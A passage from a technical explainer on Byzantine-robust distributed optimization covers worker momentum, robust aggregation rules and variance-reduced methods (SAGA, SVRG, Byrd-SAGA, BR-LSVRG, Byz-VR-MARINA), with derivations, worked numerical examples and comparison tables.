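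The formula predicts the direction correctly and the growth roughly, but not the size of the benefit. One likely reason is that η decreases as the run gets longer in the theorem, whereas the experiment kept it at 0.1. With η fixed, a larger batch was the only way to reduce the noise.

The best batch size also depends on the attack. When three Byzantine clients instead sent −10 times the true values, the geometric median did best with batches of 64. The influence of such messages is easy to limit, so reducing the noise in honest gradients helps less.

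Large batches reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks, as the second column shows. To limit this loss, Yang and colleagues divide the aggregated momentum by its length, so that every update moves the model a distance of exactly γ. Under ALIE with three attackers, this raised the best accuracy from 83.3% to 86.0% for the coordinate-wise median and from 87.6% to 89.1% for the geometric median. The best batch size for the normalised method, again according to a bound, increases with δ, does not depend on N, and stays above zero when δ = 0.

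Yang and colleagues analyse only the case where clients have identical data. According to *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, in 2026 Bolatov and colleagues extended the analysis of normalised momentum to clients with different data, under a weaker smoothness assumption.

### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, an honest client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that average instead of the latest gradient:

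$$v_{i,t}=(1-\eta)\,v_{i,t-1}+\eta\,g_i(x_t).$$

The weight η lies between 0 and 1, and η = 1 gives the plain gradient. Expanding the formula shows that a gradient from k rounds ago has weight η(1 − η)^k. For η = 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and the seven newest gradients carry just over half of the total. The client must store one extra vector the size of the model.

To find how much noise is left, suppose for the moment that the model does not move. Each new gradient then has fresh noise of variance σ², independent of the noise already in the average. If V is the variance of the average once it has settled, it must satisfy V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², and solving for V gives

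$$V=\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{1-(1-\eta)^2}=\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2.$$

Momentum reduces noise as much as a plain average over (2 − η)/η gradients. For η = 0.1, the variance is 0.053σ², the same as without momentum but with a batch 19 times as large. For η = 0.01, it is 0.005σ², equivalent to a batch 199 times as large. With batches of b samples, both variances shrink by a further factor of b.

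The variance takes time to settle. A client that starts with one plain gradient has variance σ² at first, and with η = 0.1 the variance is still about 0.17σ² ten rounds later. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the mean squared distance between two honest clients' messages in round t by 2σ²(η + (1 − η)^(t−1)). The (1 − η)^(t−1) term accounts for this start-up noise, which also produces the 1/√b term in the batch-size bound.

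Momentum spreads each gradient's noise over many rounds but does not remove it from the training run as a whole. Each gradient's weights over all later rounds add up to 1, so its noise eventually moves the model as far as it would have in plain SGD. Spreading out this movement makes the honest messages agree more closely in any one round, which helps the aggregator.

In the earlier example with 70 clients and the median, 20 attackers could shift the result by 0.52σ in every round. With η = 0.1, the standard deviation of the honest messages falls to 0.23σ, and the largest shift falls to 0.12σ. An attacker who kept sending the true gradient plus 0.52σ would now be 2.3 standard deviations from the true gradient, farther than nearly all honest clients. Attackers do not have to compute momentum themselves, but their messages must fall within a narrower range to resemble honest ones.

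The averaged form of momentum is v ← (1 − η)v + ηg. Many software libraries leave out the factor η on the new gradient and use v ← (1 − η)v + g. The messages are then 1/η times as long, and multiplying the step size by η gives the same training run. The radius in centered clipping must also fit the spread of the messages, so Karimireddy and colleagues multiply it by η when they use the averaged form.

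### The lag when the model moves

In a real run, the model changes between rounds, so the average includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. Even without sampling noise, v would therefore differ from the current gradient by a bias called the lag.

Suppose every step has length s. On an L-smooth loss, a gradient from k rounds ago differs from the current one by at most Lks. Weighting these differences by η(1 − η)^k and adding them up gives

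$$\text{lag}\ \le\ Ls\,\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

The gradients in the average have a mean age of (1 − η)/η rounds, or 9 rounds for η = 0.1. The bound is exact when the model moves in a straight line and the gradient changes at a constant rate.

So a smaller η reduces the noise but increases the lag. The table shows both when σ = 1 and every step changes the true gradient by 0.01 in the same direction.

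| η | Noise variance | Squared lag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.001 | 0.177 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.061 |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

The best value of η here is about 0.07, but attackers change the balance between noise and lag. If all honest clients have the same data, they all have the same lag, so it doesn't spread their messages apart or make attackers harder to detect. The aggregator's error bound multiplies the noise by κ but not the lag. For the trimmed mean with 20 Byzantine clients among 70, κ is about 6.7, and the sum of the squared lag and κ times the noise is smallest when η is about 0.04. A smaller η, and therefore a longer memory, is better when there are more Byzantine clients.

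Karimireddy and colleagues track noise and lag together in one inequality. For a single client whose momentum drives the model directly, let e_t be the difference between the momentum and the true gradient. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)\mathbb{E}\|e_{t-1}\|^2+L^2\gamma^2(1-\eta)\Big(1+\frac{2}{\eta}\Big)\mathbb{E}\|v_{t-1}\|^2+\eta^2\sigma^2.$$

The first term is the old error, which fades. The second is the error from the model's latest step, and the third is new sampling noise. For small η, the total settles at no more than about 2ησ² + 4L²γ²‖v‖²/η². The first part of this bound comes from sampling noise and depends on η but not γ, while the second comes from the model's steps and depends on the ratio γ/η.

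A client can therefore make η small without a large lag if the server also shrinks the step size γ. The proof for the Byzantine case sets η = 8Lγ. The lag is then at most an eighth of the length of v, the vector that moves the model, however small η becomes. This follows from the earlier lag formula with s = γ‖v‖.

### Why clients must average before the server aggregates

Ordinary training with momentum often averages gradients over rounds at the server, after combining the clients' gradients. If the server combines them with a plain mean, the result is the same as if each client had averaged its own gradients first, because the mean is linear. A robust aggregator is not linear, so the order can change the result.

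If the server aggregates before averaging over rounds, the aggregator receives gradients with their full noise. In the median example, the attackers shift each round's result by 0.52σ, always in the same direction. A running average of these results smooths their random part, but its bias is still 0.52σ. If the clients average their gradients over rounds before the server aggregates, the bias is 0.12σ.

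The same holds without attackers when the noise is skewed. For the density 3/x⁴ in the earlier example, averaging over rounds at the server leaves the median at about 1.26, below the mean of 1.5. If every client instead uses η = 0.01, the standard deviation of the messages falls from 0.87 to 0.06. A distribution's median is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, so their median is within 0.06 of 1.5.

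Averaging at the server also leaves the earlier lower bound of order δσ²/μ in place. Worker momentum avoids this bound because it keeps a separate running average for each client. The server could compute and aggregate these separate averages to the same effect, but it would have to store n vectors. This would not restrict the attackers any further, because a Byzantine client can choose its messages to give its running average any value.

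El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found in experiments that client-side momentum helps several defences against ALIE and inner-product manipulation, but they did not prove convergence.

### Convergence guarantees

Karimireddy and colleagues supplied one in 2021. They assume, as in their lower bound, that honest clients have identical data distributions and independent noise of variance at most σ², and that the set of Byzantine clients is fixed. The loss must be L-smooth and bounded below but need not be convex. The aggregator must be (δ,c)-robust.

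The clients start from a plain gradient and then use η = 8Lγ, with a constant step size of order √(Δ/(LTσ²(1/n + cδ))), capped at 1/(8L). Leaving out factors that do not depend on T and terms that shrink faster, the guarantee is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+c\delta\Big)}.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, so Byzantine clients slow training but cannot stop the gradient from shrinking to zero. Adding clients reduces only the 1/n term, so once 1/n is well below cδ, adding more no longer speeds up convergence. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that robust mean estimation has the same limit, which no method can avoid.

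The theorem sets a much smaller η and step size when there are attackers. For example, suppose LΔ = σ², n = 70 and T = 10,000. Without attackers, η is about 0.11. With 20 Byzantine clients and the trimmed mean (cδ ≈ 3.3), η is about 0.014, so each client averages the equivalent of 142 gradients. Both η and the step size are almost eight times smaller than without attackers.

At the time, few rules had a proof of (δ,c)-robustness. Centered clipping had one for at most a tenth of the clients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, objected to this limit and to the need to know the gradient variance in advance, which the clipping radius depends on. They proposed a different requirement on the aggregator. A rule F is a resilient averaging rule with coefficient λ if, for any n vectors and any subset S of G of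 them with average v̄_S,

$$\|F(v_1,\dots,v_n)-\bar v_S\|\ \le\ \lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\|v_i-v_j\|.$$

This condition involves no probabilities, so one can check whether an aggregation rule satisfies it without knowing anything about the training run. The trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a variant of Krum all satisfy it for any δ below one half. Farhadkhani and colleagues could not prove that centered clipping does.

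Their theorem makes the same assumptions about the loss, the data and the noise. With a constant step size proportional to 1/(σ√T) and η close to 12Lγ, a model picked at random from the run satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1G+\lambda^2G\Big)}\right).$$

The proof splits the error into drift, the distance of each honest momentum from the honest average, and deviation, the distance of that average from the true gradient. More averaging reduces the drift but increases the deviation. The deviation invalidates the usual proof that the loss falls on average each round, so Farhadkhani and colleagues instead follow a weighted sum of the loss and the squared deviation, and choose η so that they can prove convergence from this sum.

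The theorem covers many rules, but the factor λ²G makes it weak for large federations. The requirement uses the largest distance between any two honest vectors, which can be far larger than a typical distance. With 20 Byzantine clients among 70, λ is about 2.1 for the geometric median, so λ²G is about 219. This factor grows in proportion to n if δ stays the same.

Minimum diameter averaging does better. It averages the G vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest. In the same example, its λ is 0.8, twice the lowest value any rule can have, and λ²G is 32. However, the server would have to search about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ subsets of clients.

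Later work uses a κ that depends on the average squared distance, which avoids the problem. Li and colleagues prove a bound of σ/√(GT) + √κ·σ/√T, to leading order, for clients with identical data. For the geometric median, κ is about 11.1 in this example and does not grow with n.

In image-classification experiments, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that resilient averaging withstood some attacks only with momentum, and that momentum could still fail when combined with an unsuitable aggregator.

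### Averaging twice

Li and colleagues apply the running average a second time in their method Byz-DM21. Each client computes

$$v_{i,t}=(1-\eta)v_{i,t-1}+\eta\,g_i(x_t),\qquad u_{i,t}=(1-\eta)u_{i,t-1}+\eta\,v_{i,t}$$

and bases its message on u instead of v. A gradient from k rounds ago now has weight η²(k + 1)(1 − η)^k. With η = 0.1, the newest gradient has a weight of only 0.01, and the weights peak at about 0.039 for gradients that are eight and nine rounds old.

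For a single parameter, with noise of constant variance that is unpredictable from one round to the next, adding up the squared weights gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(u)=\frac{\eta\,(2-2\eta+\eta^2)}{(2-\eta)^3}\,\sigma^2.$$

At η = 0.1, the variance after the second average is 0.181σ²/6.859, or 0.026σ², compared with 0.053σ² for single momentum. The ratio of the first variance to the second is (2 − 2η + η²)/(2 − η)², which approaches one half as η goes to zero. At η = 0.5 it is 0.56, so the second average helps less when η is large.

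The second average also increases the lag, doubling the mean age of the gradients to 2(1 − η)/η, which is 18 rounds at η = 0.1. A client using single momentum can also halve the variance by roughly halving η. With η = 1/19, the mean age is also 18 rounds and the variance is 0.027σ². The second average therefore removes hardly any more noise than single momentum with the same lag.

Double momentum does make the messages smoother over time. At equal mean age, the mean-square change in the noise from one round to the next is about a tenth of that with single momentum. This matters in Byz-DM21 because clients send compressed changes instead of whole vectors. The improvement Li and colleagues prove over an earlier single-momentum method is in the error terms from compression.

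### The noise that remains

When b and η stay constant, the noise of an honest message under single momentum settles at ησ²/((2 − η)b), however close the model is to a minimum. The convergence theorem for Byz-DM21 also has a part that does not shrink with T. Its main term, 4η(64κ + 7)σ², goes to zero only if η does. The constants are too large for practical use, since at η = 0.1 and κ = 6.7 this term alone is more than 170σ². Another part, 32κζ², comes from differences between clients' data and does not depend on η.

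The geometric median with 20 Byzantine clients among 70 gives a more realistic idea of the remaining noise. For σ² = 0.1, batches of 32 and momentum with η = 0.1 together lower the guaranteed-progress threshold from 1.05 to about 0.043, if the lag is negligible. Lowering it by another factor of ten would require increasing b/η a hundredfold, for example by using batches of 3,200 at the same η. As the gradient shrinks to zero, keeping the noise below it would require clients to keep enlarging their batches until they used all m samples in every round, or to keep reducing η while the server took ever smaller steps.

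## How do SAGA and SVRG make sampling noise vanish?

A client can also reduce noise by subtracting a quantity with nearly the same random error as its gradient. Averaging over batches or rounds leaves some noise at any fixed setting, whereas subtraction can remove all of it as training converges. *Variance-Reduced Methods for Machine Learning* (Gower, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) defines a variance-reduced method as one in which the variance of the gradient estimate goes to zero while the step size stays constant.

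### Control variates

Suppose a client estimates the mean of a random quantity X from a single draw. A second quantity Y, drawn at the same time, is correlated with X and has a known mean. The corrected estimate X − Y + E[Y] has the same mean as X, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Y is the control variate. If X and Y both have variance 5 and their correlation is 0.99, the corrected estimate has variance 0.1. If they are uncorrelated, the correction doubles the variance to 10.

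For a stochastic gradient, X is the gradient of a randomly drawn sample at the current model x. A good choice for Y is the gradient of the same sample at some other model close to x. In an idealised method that Gower and colleagues use as an illustration, the other model is the minimiser x*. Client i would then send

$$\nabla f_{i,j}(x)-\nabla f_{i,j}(x^*)+\nabla f_i(x^*).$$

Once x reaches x*, the first two terms cancel, and the client sends its exact full gradient whichever sample it draws. Nobody knows the gradients at x* in advance, so practical methods use gradients from earlier models, which approach x* as training converges.

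Worker momentum also reuses old gradients, but it gives the most weight to recently drawn samples. Gower and colleagues point out that such an average does not converge to the full gradient, which weights all m samples equally.

### SAGA

The method of Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2014), in *SAGA*, keeps the latest gradient computed from each sample. In the federated version, client i has a table of m vectors α_{i,1}, …, α_{i,m} and their average ᾱ_i. The entry α_{i,j} is the gradient of sample j at φ_{i,j}, the model at which the client last drew that sample. The client fills the table with m gradients at the starting model and then repeats three steps:

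1. It draws a sample j at random and computes the new gradient ∇f_{i,j}(x).
2. It sends the corrected gradient v_i = ∇f_{i,j}(x) − α_{i,j} + ᾱ_i.
3. It replaces α_{i,j} with the new gradient and adds 1/m of the change to ᾱ_i.

The corrected gradient is unbiased no matter how old the entries are, because the average of α_{i,j} over all j is ᾱ_i. The client must use the old average in step 2 because the updated one already contains part of the correction.

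In a small example, one client holds four samples with losses (x − a)²/2, where a is −3, −1, 1 and 3. The gradient of a sample is x − a, and the full gradient is x. A plain stochastic gradient differs from the full gradient by −a, so its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 at every x, including the minimum at 0. If the client last drew the four samples when the model was at 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its stored gradients average 0.1. The table shows what it can then send at x = 0.

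| a | Stored point | Stored gradient | New gradient at x = 0 | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3 | −0.1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0.1 |

The corrected gradients have variance 0.005, a thousandth of the original. The values of a cancel, and only the variance of the four stored points remains. *Variance Reduction Note 6* (Fareed and Lodhi, 2026) proves this for two samples of equal curvature and notes that, as a side effect, half of the possible draws move the model away from the minimum it has already reached. But if the client draws the first sample, the stored point 0.2 becomes 0, and the variance in the next round falls to 0.0025.

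For general losses, the noise depends on how far the model has moved since the client computed its stored gradients. If each sample's loss is L-smooth,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_i-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|x-\varphi_{i,j}\|^2.$$

As the model converges, all stored points approach it and the right-hand side goes to zero. This may take a while for a large dataset, because a client that draws one sample per round has probability (1 − 1/m)^k of missing any given sample for k rounds in a row. After m rounds, about 37% of the entries still have their initial values. With 1,000 samples, drawing every sample at least once takes about 7,500 rounds on average.

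On a single machine with convex sample losses and a strongly convex average, Fareed and Lodhi prove that a step size of 1/(6L) guarantees progress from the first step. A weighted sum of the squared distance to x* and the table's mean squared error shrinks in expectation by at least the fraction min{μ/(6L), 1/(2m)} per step. The number of steps needed to reach a target error ε therefore grows in proportion to log(1/ε). For plain SGD, which has to shrink its step size to overcome its noise, it grows in proportion to 1/ε.

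### SVRG and its loopless form

SVRG, short for stochastic variance-reduced gradient, replaces the table with a single reference model w. The client computes its full gradient at w once and then uses

$$v_i=\nabla f_{i,j}(x)-\nabla f_{i,j}(w)+\nabla f_i(w)$$

for many rounds, evaluating the sampled gradient at both x and w each time. In the four-sample example, the result is exactly x whatever w is, because moving from w to x changes all four gradients by the same amount. SAGA still had some noise there because its stored points differed from one another.

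This exactness depends on equal curvature. If two of the four losses had curvature 1 and the other two had curvature 3, the variance would be (x − w)², or 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 from the reference. It would go to zero as both models approached the minimum.

The original SVRG updates w after a fixed number of steps, and the theoretically best number depends on μ, which is often unknown. In *Don't Jump Through Hoops and Remove Those Loops*, Kovalev, Horváth and Richtárik (2019) replaced this schedule with a random one, in which w moves to the current model with a small probability p in each round. They prove that the total number of gradients is of order (m + L/μ) log(1/ε) for any p between 1/m and μ/L, so the choice of p within that range matters little. The quantity that shrinks in their proof includes the average squared difference between the gradients at w and those at x*.

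### Byrd-SAGA

Wu and colleagues combined SAGA with the geometric median and named the result Byrd-SAGA, for Byzantine-resilient distributed SAGA. Honest clients follow the three steps above, and the server takes the geometric median of all the messages instead of their mean. Let S be the average squared distance between the current model and the stored points, over all samples of all honest clients. Together with the geometric-median lemma and its factor C, the noise bound for SAGA gives

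$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\nabla f(x)\|^2\ \le\ C^2\,(L^2S+\zeta^2).$$

L²S has taken the place of σ², so the attackers' room to manoeuvre shrinks as the stored gradients become more accurate.

The table compares the theorem for Byrd-SAGA with the one for robust SGD (plain stochastic gradients combined by the geometric median). Both theorems assume an L-smooth, strongly convex loss and bound the mean squared distance to x*. Both allow the server to approximate the geometric median, but the table omits the term this adds to each error floor.

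| | Robust SGD | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Variation that must have a bound | σ² and ζ² | ζ² only |
| Largest step size γ | μ/(2L²) | μ/(4√5 m²CL²) |
| Factor per round | 1 − γμ | 1 − γμ/2 |
| Error floor | 4C²(σ² + ζ²)/μ² | 10C²ζ²/μ² |

If all honest clients hold the same data, ζ is zero and Byrd-SAGA converges to x* however large σ² is, while robust SGD still has an error floor. When clients hold different data, both methods have an error floor that depends on ζ², which a later section explains.

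The constants also matter in that case, because Byrd-SAGA has the lower guaranteed floor only if σ² is more than 1.5 times ζ². In the first section's example, where three clients held two samples each, σ² was 1 and ζ² about 2.67, so the floor would be about 14.7C²/μ² for robust SGD and 26.7C²/μ² for Byrd-SAGA. When every client held all six samples, σ² was 3.67 and ζ² was zero, so robust SGD would have the same floor as before and Byrd-SAGA's would be zero. The larger constant comes from the proof and does not mean that Byrd-SAGA performs worse in practice.

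The lower bound of order δσ²/μ applies only to permutation-invariant methods, and SAGA is not one, so its zero floor does not contradict the bound. Each client corrects its gradients with its own table, so shuffling the raw gradients among clients would change the messages. Worker momentum is also outside the bound because it keeps a separate memory for each client.

The same combination also works without a central server. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023) combines either SAGA or loopless SVRG with a penalty on differences between neighbouring clients' models. Both versions converge at a geometric rate to an error that does not depend on the sampling noise.

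### The price of a biased aggregate

Byrd-SAGA's guaranteed convergence is extremely slow. Suppose each client holds 1,000 samples, L/μ is 100 and nobody attacks, so C = 2. At the largest permitted step size, the part of the bound that shrinks over time takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ rounds to halve. It takes about 14,000 rounds for robust SGD and about 1,400 steps for ordinary SAGA on one machine with 1,000 samples. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore argue that Byrd-SAGA does not show the full potential of variance reduction.

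They trace the problem to bias. Each honest message is unbiased, meaning its expectation is the client's full gradient, so the mean of the honest messages is also unbiased. The geometric median of these messages is biased, even if the server computes it exactly and no attacker takes part.

One outdated entry per client is enough to show this. Suppose three honest clients each hold the four samples from the earlier example, with three stored points at 0 and the fourth at −4. Each client then sends x + 3 with probability 1/4 and x − 1 with probability 3/4, which averages to x. The median of the three messages is x + 3 only if at least two clients draw the outdated sample, which happens with probability 10/64. The expected median is therefore x − 0.375.

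Bias makes errors much more expensive in the proof. When a gradient estimate is unbiased, its random errors have no first-order effect on the expected distance to x*, and its variance enters the bound with a factor of γ². A biased estimate can push the model in the wrong direction on average. Wu and colleagues therefore use the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2\ \le\ (1-\gamma\mu)\,\|x_t-x^*\|^2+\frac{2\gamma}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\nabla f(x_t)\|^2,$$

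where the error has a factor of 2γ/μ. This is 2/(γμ) times as large as γ². With SAGA's step size of 1/(6L) and L/μ = 100, the ratio is 1,200. The step size must be small enough for the stored gradients to stay accurate despite this extra weight.

According to Gorbunov and colleagues, a different robust aggregator would not solve the problem, because all known ones are biased in general. Bias caused similar trouble for SAG, a predecessor of SAGA that sends the updated table average itself. For the same table, this estimate has 1/m² of the variance of SAGA's, but it is biased, and SAG's original convergence proof needed computer assistance. *A Short and Unified Convergence Analysis of the SAG, SAGA, and IAG Algorithms* (Zhu, Heath and Mitra, 2026) gives a short proof that covers both methods. The proof handles the delay in refreshing stored gradients but does not include attackers.

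The factor 1/m² in the step size, however, comes from a loose step in the proof and not from bias. In each round, a client refreshes one of its m entries, which reduces S by a factor of 1 − 1/m on average, while the movement of the model increases it. To separate the two effects, the proof uses the inequality

$$\|a+b\|^2\le(1+1/\beta)\|a\|^2+(1+\beta)\|b\|^2$$

with β = 1/m. The factor for the old value of S is then (1 + 1/m)(1 − 1/m) = 1 − 1/m², so most of the guaranteed improvement is gone. With β = 1/(2m), the factor would be at most 1 − 1/(2m). Carrying this through the rest of the proof gives a step size limit of μ/(√240 mCL²) with the same error floor.

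In the example with 1,000 samples, this change reduces the halving time from 2.5 × 10¹¹ rounds to about 4.3 × 10⁸. That is still far too slow to be useful, because the number of rounds also grows with (L/μ)².

Wu and colleagues exceeded this limit in their experiments. On one logistic regression problem with about 1,000 samples per client, they used a step size of 0.02, at least 5,900 times larger than their theorem allows. Byrd-SAGA still reached a lower loss than robust SGD under all three attacks tested, as a later section describes. The theorem thus explains which kinds of noise affect the final error but gives no realistic estimate of training time.

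### BR-LSVRG

Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, pair the loopless form of SVRG with a stronger aggregator. In their method, BR-LSVRG, every client has access to the same m samples, so ζ = 0. This fits volunteers who train a model on a public dataset, but not hospitals with separate records. Each honest client keeps its own reference model w_i, draws b samples and sends

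$$v_i=\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(\nabla f_{j_k}(x)-\nabla f_{j_k}(w_i)\big)+\nabla f(w_i).$$

Here f_j is the loss on sample j. It has no client index because the clients share the same data. With probability p, usually b/m, the client then sets w_i to the current model.

The aggregator must be (δ,c)-robust without knowing the size of the noise. Median-type rules do not meet this requirement by themselves, but they do with bucketing, in which the server shuffles the n messages, averages them in groups of s and applies the rule to the group averages. The group size s is about δ_max/δ, where δ_max is the largest Byzantine share that the rule can handle. With few attackers the groups are large, so the result approaches the plain mean and the error that medians make without an attack disappears. Bucketing gives a constant c for the geometric median when δ_max is below one half, and for Krum when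 it is below one quarter. For the coordinate-wise median, c can grow in proportion to the number of model parameters.

The first theorem assumes that the sampling noise is at most σ² everywhere. For step sizes up to min{1/(12L), p/μ}, BR-LSVRG converges at a geometric rate to an error floor of about

$$\frac{32\,c\delta\sigma^2}{b\mu^2}.$$

The floor vanishes when there are no attackers, unlike the floor for robust SGD with the geometric median. With attackers, it still contains σ²/b, even though the method reduces variance. The proof bounds the noise of v_i by adding the noise of its two sampled gradients, ignoring that the two noise terms largely cancel near the minimum.

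The second theorem makes use of this cancellation and needs no bound on σ². It guarantees convergence to x* at a geometric rate if

$$\gamma\le\min\Big\{\frac{1}{144L},\frac{p}{\mu}\Big\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b\ge\max\Big\{1,\frac{c\delta}{\gamma\mu}\Big\}.$$

The large batches are again needed because of bias. Part of the aggregator's squared error is at most 16Lcδ/b times the current excess loss, and the analysis multiplies this error by 1/μ. Each step also makes progress in proportion to the excess loss. The analysis guarantees that this progress outweighs the error only when b is large compared with cδL/μ.

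At the step size 1/(144L), the condition becomes b ≥ 144cδL/μ. In the experiments of Fedin and Gorbunov, 3 of 16 clients were Byzantine and the regularisation guaranteed that L/μ was at most 1,000. If L/μ were 1,000, the theorem would require batches of at least 27,000 samples even with c = 1, and two of their four datasets are smaller than that. The method still reached high accuracy with batches of 1% of the data. Fedin and Gorbunov believe that some dependence on the batch size is unavoidable in the worst case.

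When the batch is large enough, the number of rounds is of order (L/μ + m/b) log(1/ε). Without attackers, this matches the bound for ordinary loopless SVRG. The table compares it with the bounds for Byrd-SAGA and for Byz-VR-MARINA, a method by Gorbunov and colleagues that the next section explains. The last column leaves out constants and the log(1/ε) factor. Its values are for 3 Byzantine clients out of 16, c = 1, L/μ = 1,000, b = 27,000 and m = 10⁸.

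| Method | Order of the number of rounds, divided by log(1/ε) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BR-LSVRG | L/μ + m/b | 4,700 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | L/μ + m/b + (L/μ)(√m/(b√n) + m√(cδ)/b^(3/2)) | 14,600 |
| Byrd-SAGA | m²L²/(b²(1 − 2δ)μ²) | 2.2 × 10¹³ |

BR-LSVRG has the best bound of the three wherever its batch condition holds, but its advantage over Byz-VR-MARINA is large only when the dataset is very large compared with the batch. With m = 10⁶ and the other values unchanged, the two bounds differ by about 10%, which is less than the effect of the constants they omit. Byz-VR-MARINA's bound also holds for any batch size and needs only the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition rather than strong convexity.

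### Memory and computation

SAGA saves computation by using a lot of memory, and SVRG does the opposite. The table lists each method's requirements for one client with m samples and a batch size of b. A vector has as many entries as the model has parameters.

| Method | Extra memory | Gradients in a typical round | Further gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with worker momentum | 1 vector | b | None |
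| SAGA, Byrd-SAGA | m + 1 vectors | b | m at the start |
| Loopless SVRG, BR-LSVRG | 2 vectors | 2b | m at the start and after each update of w |

With p = b/m, the full gradients add an average of b gradient computations per round, so loopless SVRG computes about three times as many gradients per round as SAGA. Defazio and colleagues similarly say that the original SVRG needs two to three times as many gradients as SAGA to make the same progress in practice.

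For linear models such as logistic regression, SAGA's table is small. The gradient of a sample's loss is a single number times the sample's feature vector, which the client already has, so the client stores only m numbers and one average vector. It adds the gradient of any quadratic penalty separately. A classifier with k classes needs k − 1 numbers per sample.

This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks. A network for MNIST with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, which Wu and colleagues also tested, has about 40,000 parameters. With 1,200 samples per client, each client's table takes about 190 megabytes at four bytes per number. For a model with 10 million parameters and 1,000 samples, it would take 40 gigabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for SVRG's two vectors. Gorbunov and colleagues left Byrd-SAGA out of their experiments because of this memory use, and because standard neural network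 software computes a batch's average gradient more efficiently than separate gradients for each sample.

SVRG spreads its computation less evenly over time. A client that has just moved its reference model must go through all its data before it can send the next message, and the server must wait. In BR-LSVRG each client flips its own coin, so with 50 honest clients and p = 0.01, at least one of them is computing a full gradient in about 39% of rounds. A single coin flip for all clients would reduce this to 1% without affecting the expectations in the proof. *k-SVRG* (2018) describes a compromise between the two methods that avoids these pauses and needs memory for roughly k vectors, where the user chooses k.

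## What do recursive gradient estimators add?

SVRG's noise grows as the model moves away from the reference point w, until the client computes another full gradient. A recursive estimator instead compares each model with the previous one, which is only one step away. Each round therefore adds little noise, but noise from earlier rounds stays in the estimate. Recursive methods have better guarantees on non-convex losses. Their proofs can also handle the bias of a robust aggregator, which made Byrd-SAGA's guaranteed convergence so slow.

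### Updating the previous estimate

For a single client, leaving out the client index, the estimator is

$$v_t=v_{t-1}+\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(\nabla f_{j_k}(x_t)-\nabla f_{j_k}(x_{t-1})\big).$$

The client evaluates each sampled gradient at both the new and the previous model. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name SARAH.

The error of v_t is the error of v_{t−1} plus the sampling error of the latest gradient difference. Let ℓ be a constant such that, for one random sample, the mean squared sampling error of the difference between x and y is at most ℓ²‖x − y‖². The new error averages to zero whatever happened before, so the squares simply add:

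$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_t-\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\|v_{t-1}-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|^2+\frac{\ell^2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|^2.$$

In the earlier example with four samples, suppose again that two losses have curvature 1 and two have curvature 3. When the model moves by 0.1, a sampled gradient changes by 0.1 or 0.3 and the full gradient by 0.2, so the step adds noise with variance 0.01. After ten steps in the same direction, the recursive estimate has variance 0.1. SVRG with its reference at the starting point would have variance 1, because the model is now a distance of 1 away. Over k steps in a straight line, the recursive estimate's variance grows in proportion to k and SVRG's in proportion to k². If the steps point in random directions, both variances grow at about the same rate.

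Since old errors never fade, the client has to start afresh from time to time. SARAH computes a full gradient after a fixed number of steps, and PAGE, a 2021 method, does so with a small probability p in each round. If every step has length s, the variance under PAGE settles at

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\ell^2s^2}{b}.$$

With 1,000 samples and p = b/m, this is 999ℓ²s² for single samples and 0.95ℓ²s² for batches of 32. In both cases the noise vanishes as the steps get shorter.

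A recursive estimate is biased given the current model x_t. Its expected value is the full gradient plus the previous estimate's error, and x_t depends on that error because the last step used that estimate. The convergence proofs for SARAH and PAGE therefore cannot rely on unbiased estimates, even without a robust aggregator.

### Byz-VR-MARINA, step by step

Gorbunov and colleagues combined a PAGE-type estimator with robust aggregation. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, can also compress messages, which a later section covers. Without compression, honest clients first send their full gradients at x₀, and the server aggregates all messages into F₀. Each round then has five steps:

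1. The server flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p and broadcasts the result together with the current aggregate F_t.
2. Every client updates its copy of the model to x_{t+1} = x_t − γF_t.
3. On heads, each honest client sends its full gradient ∇f_i(x_{t+1}).
4. On tails, each honest client draws b samples and sends

$$v_{i,t+1}=F_t+\frac1b\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(\nabla f_{i,j_k}(x_{t+1})-\nabla f_{i,j_k}(x_t)\big).$$

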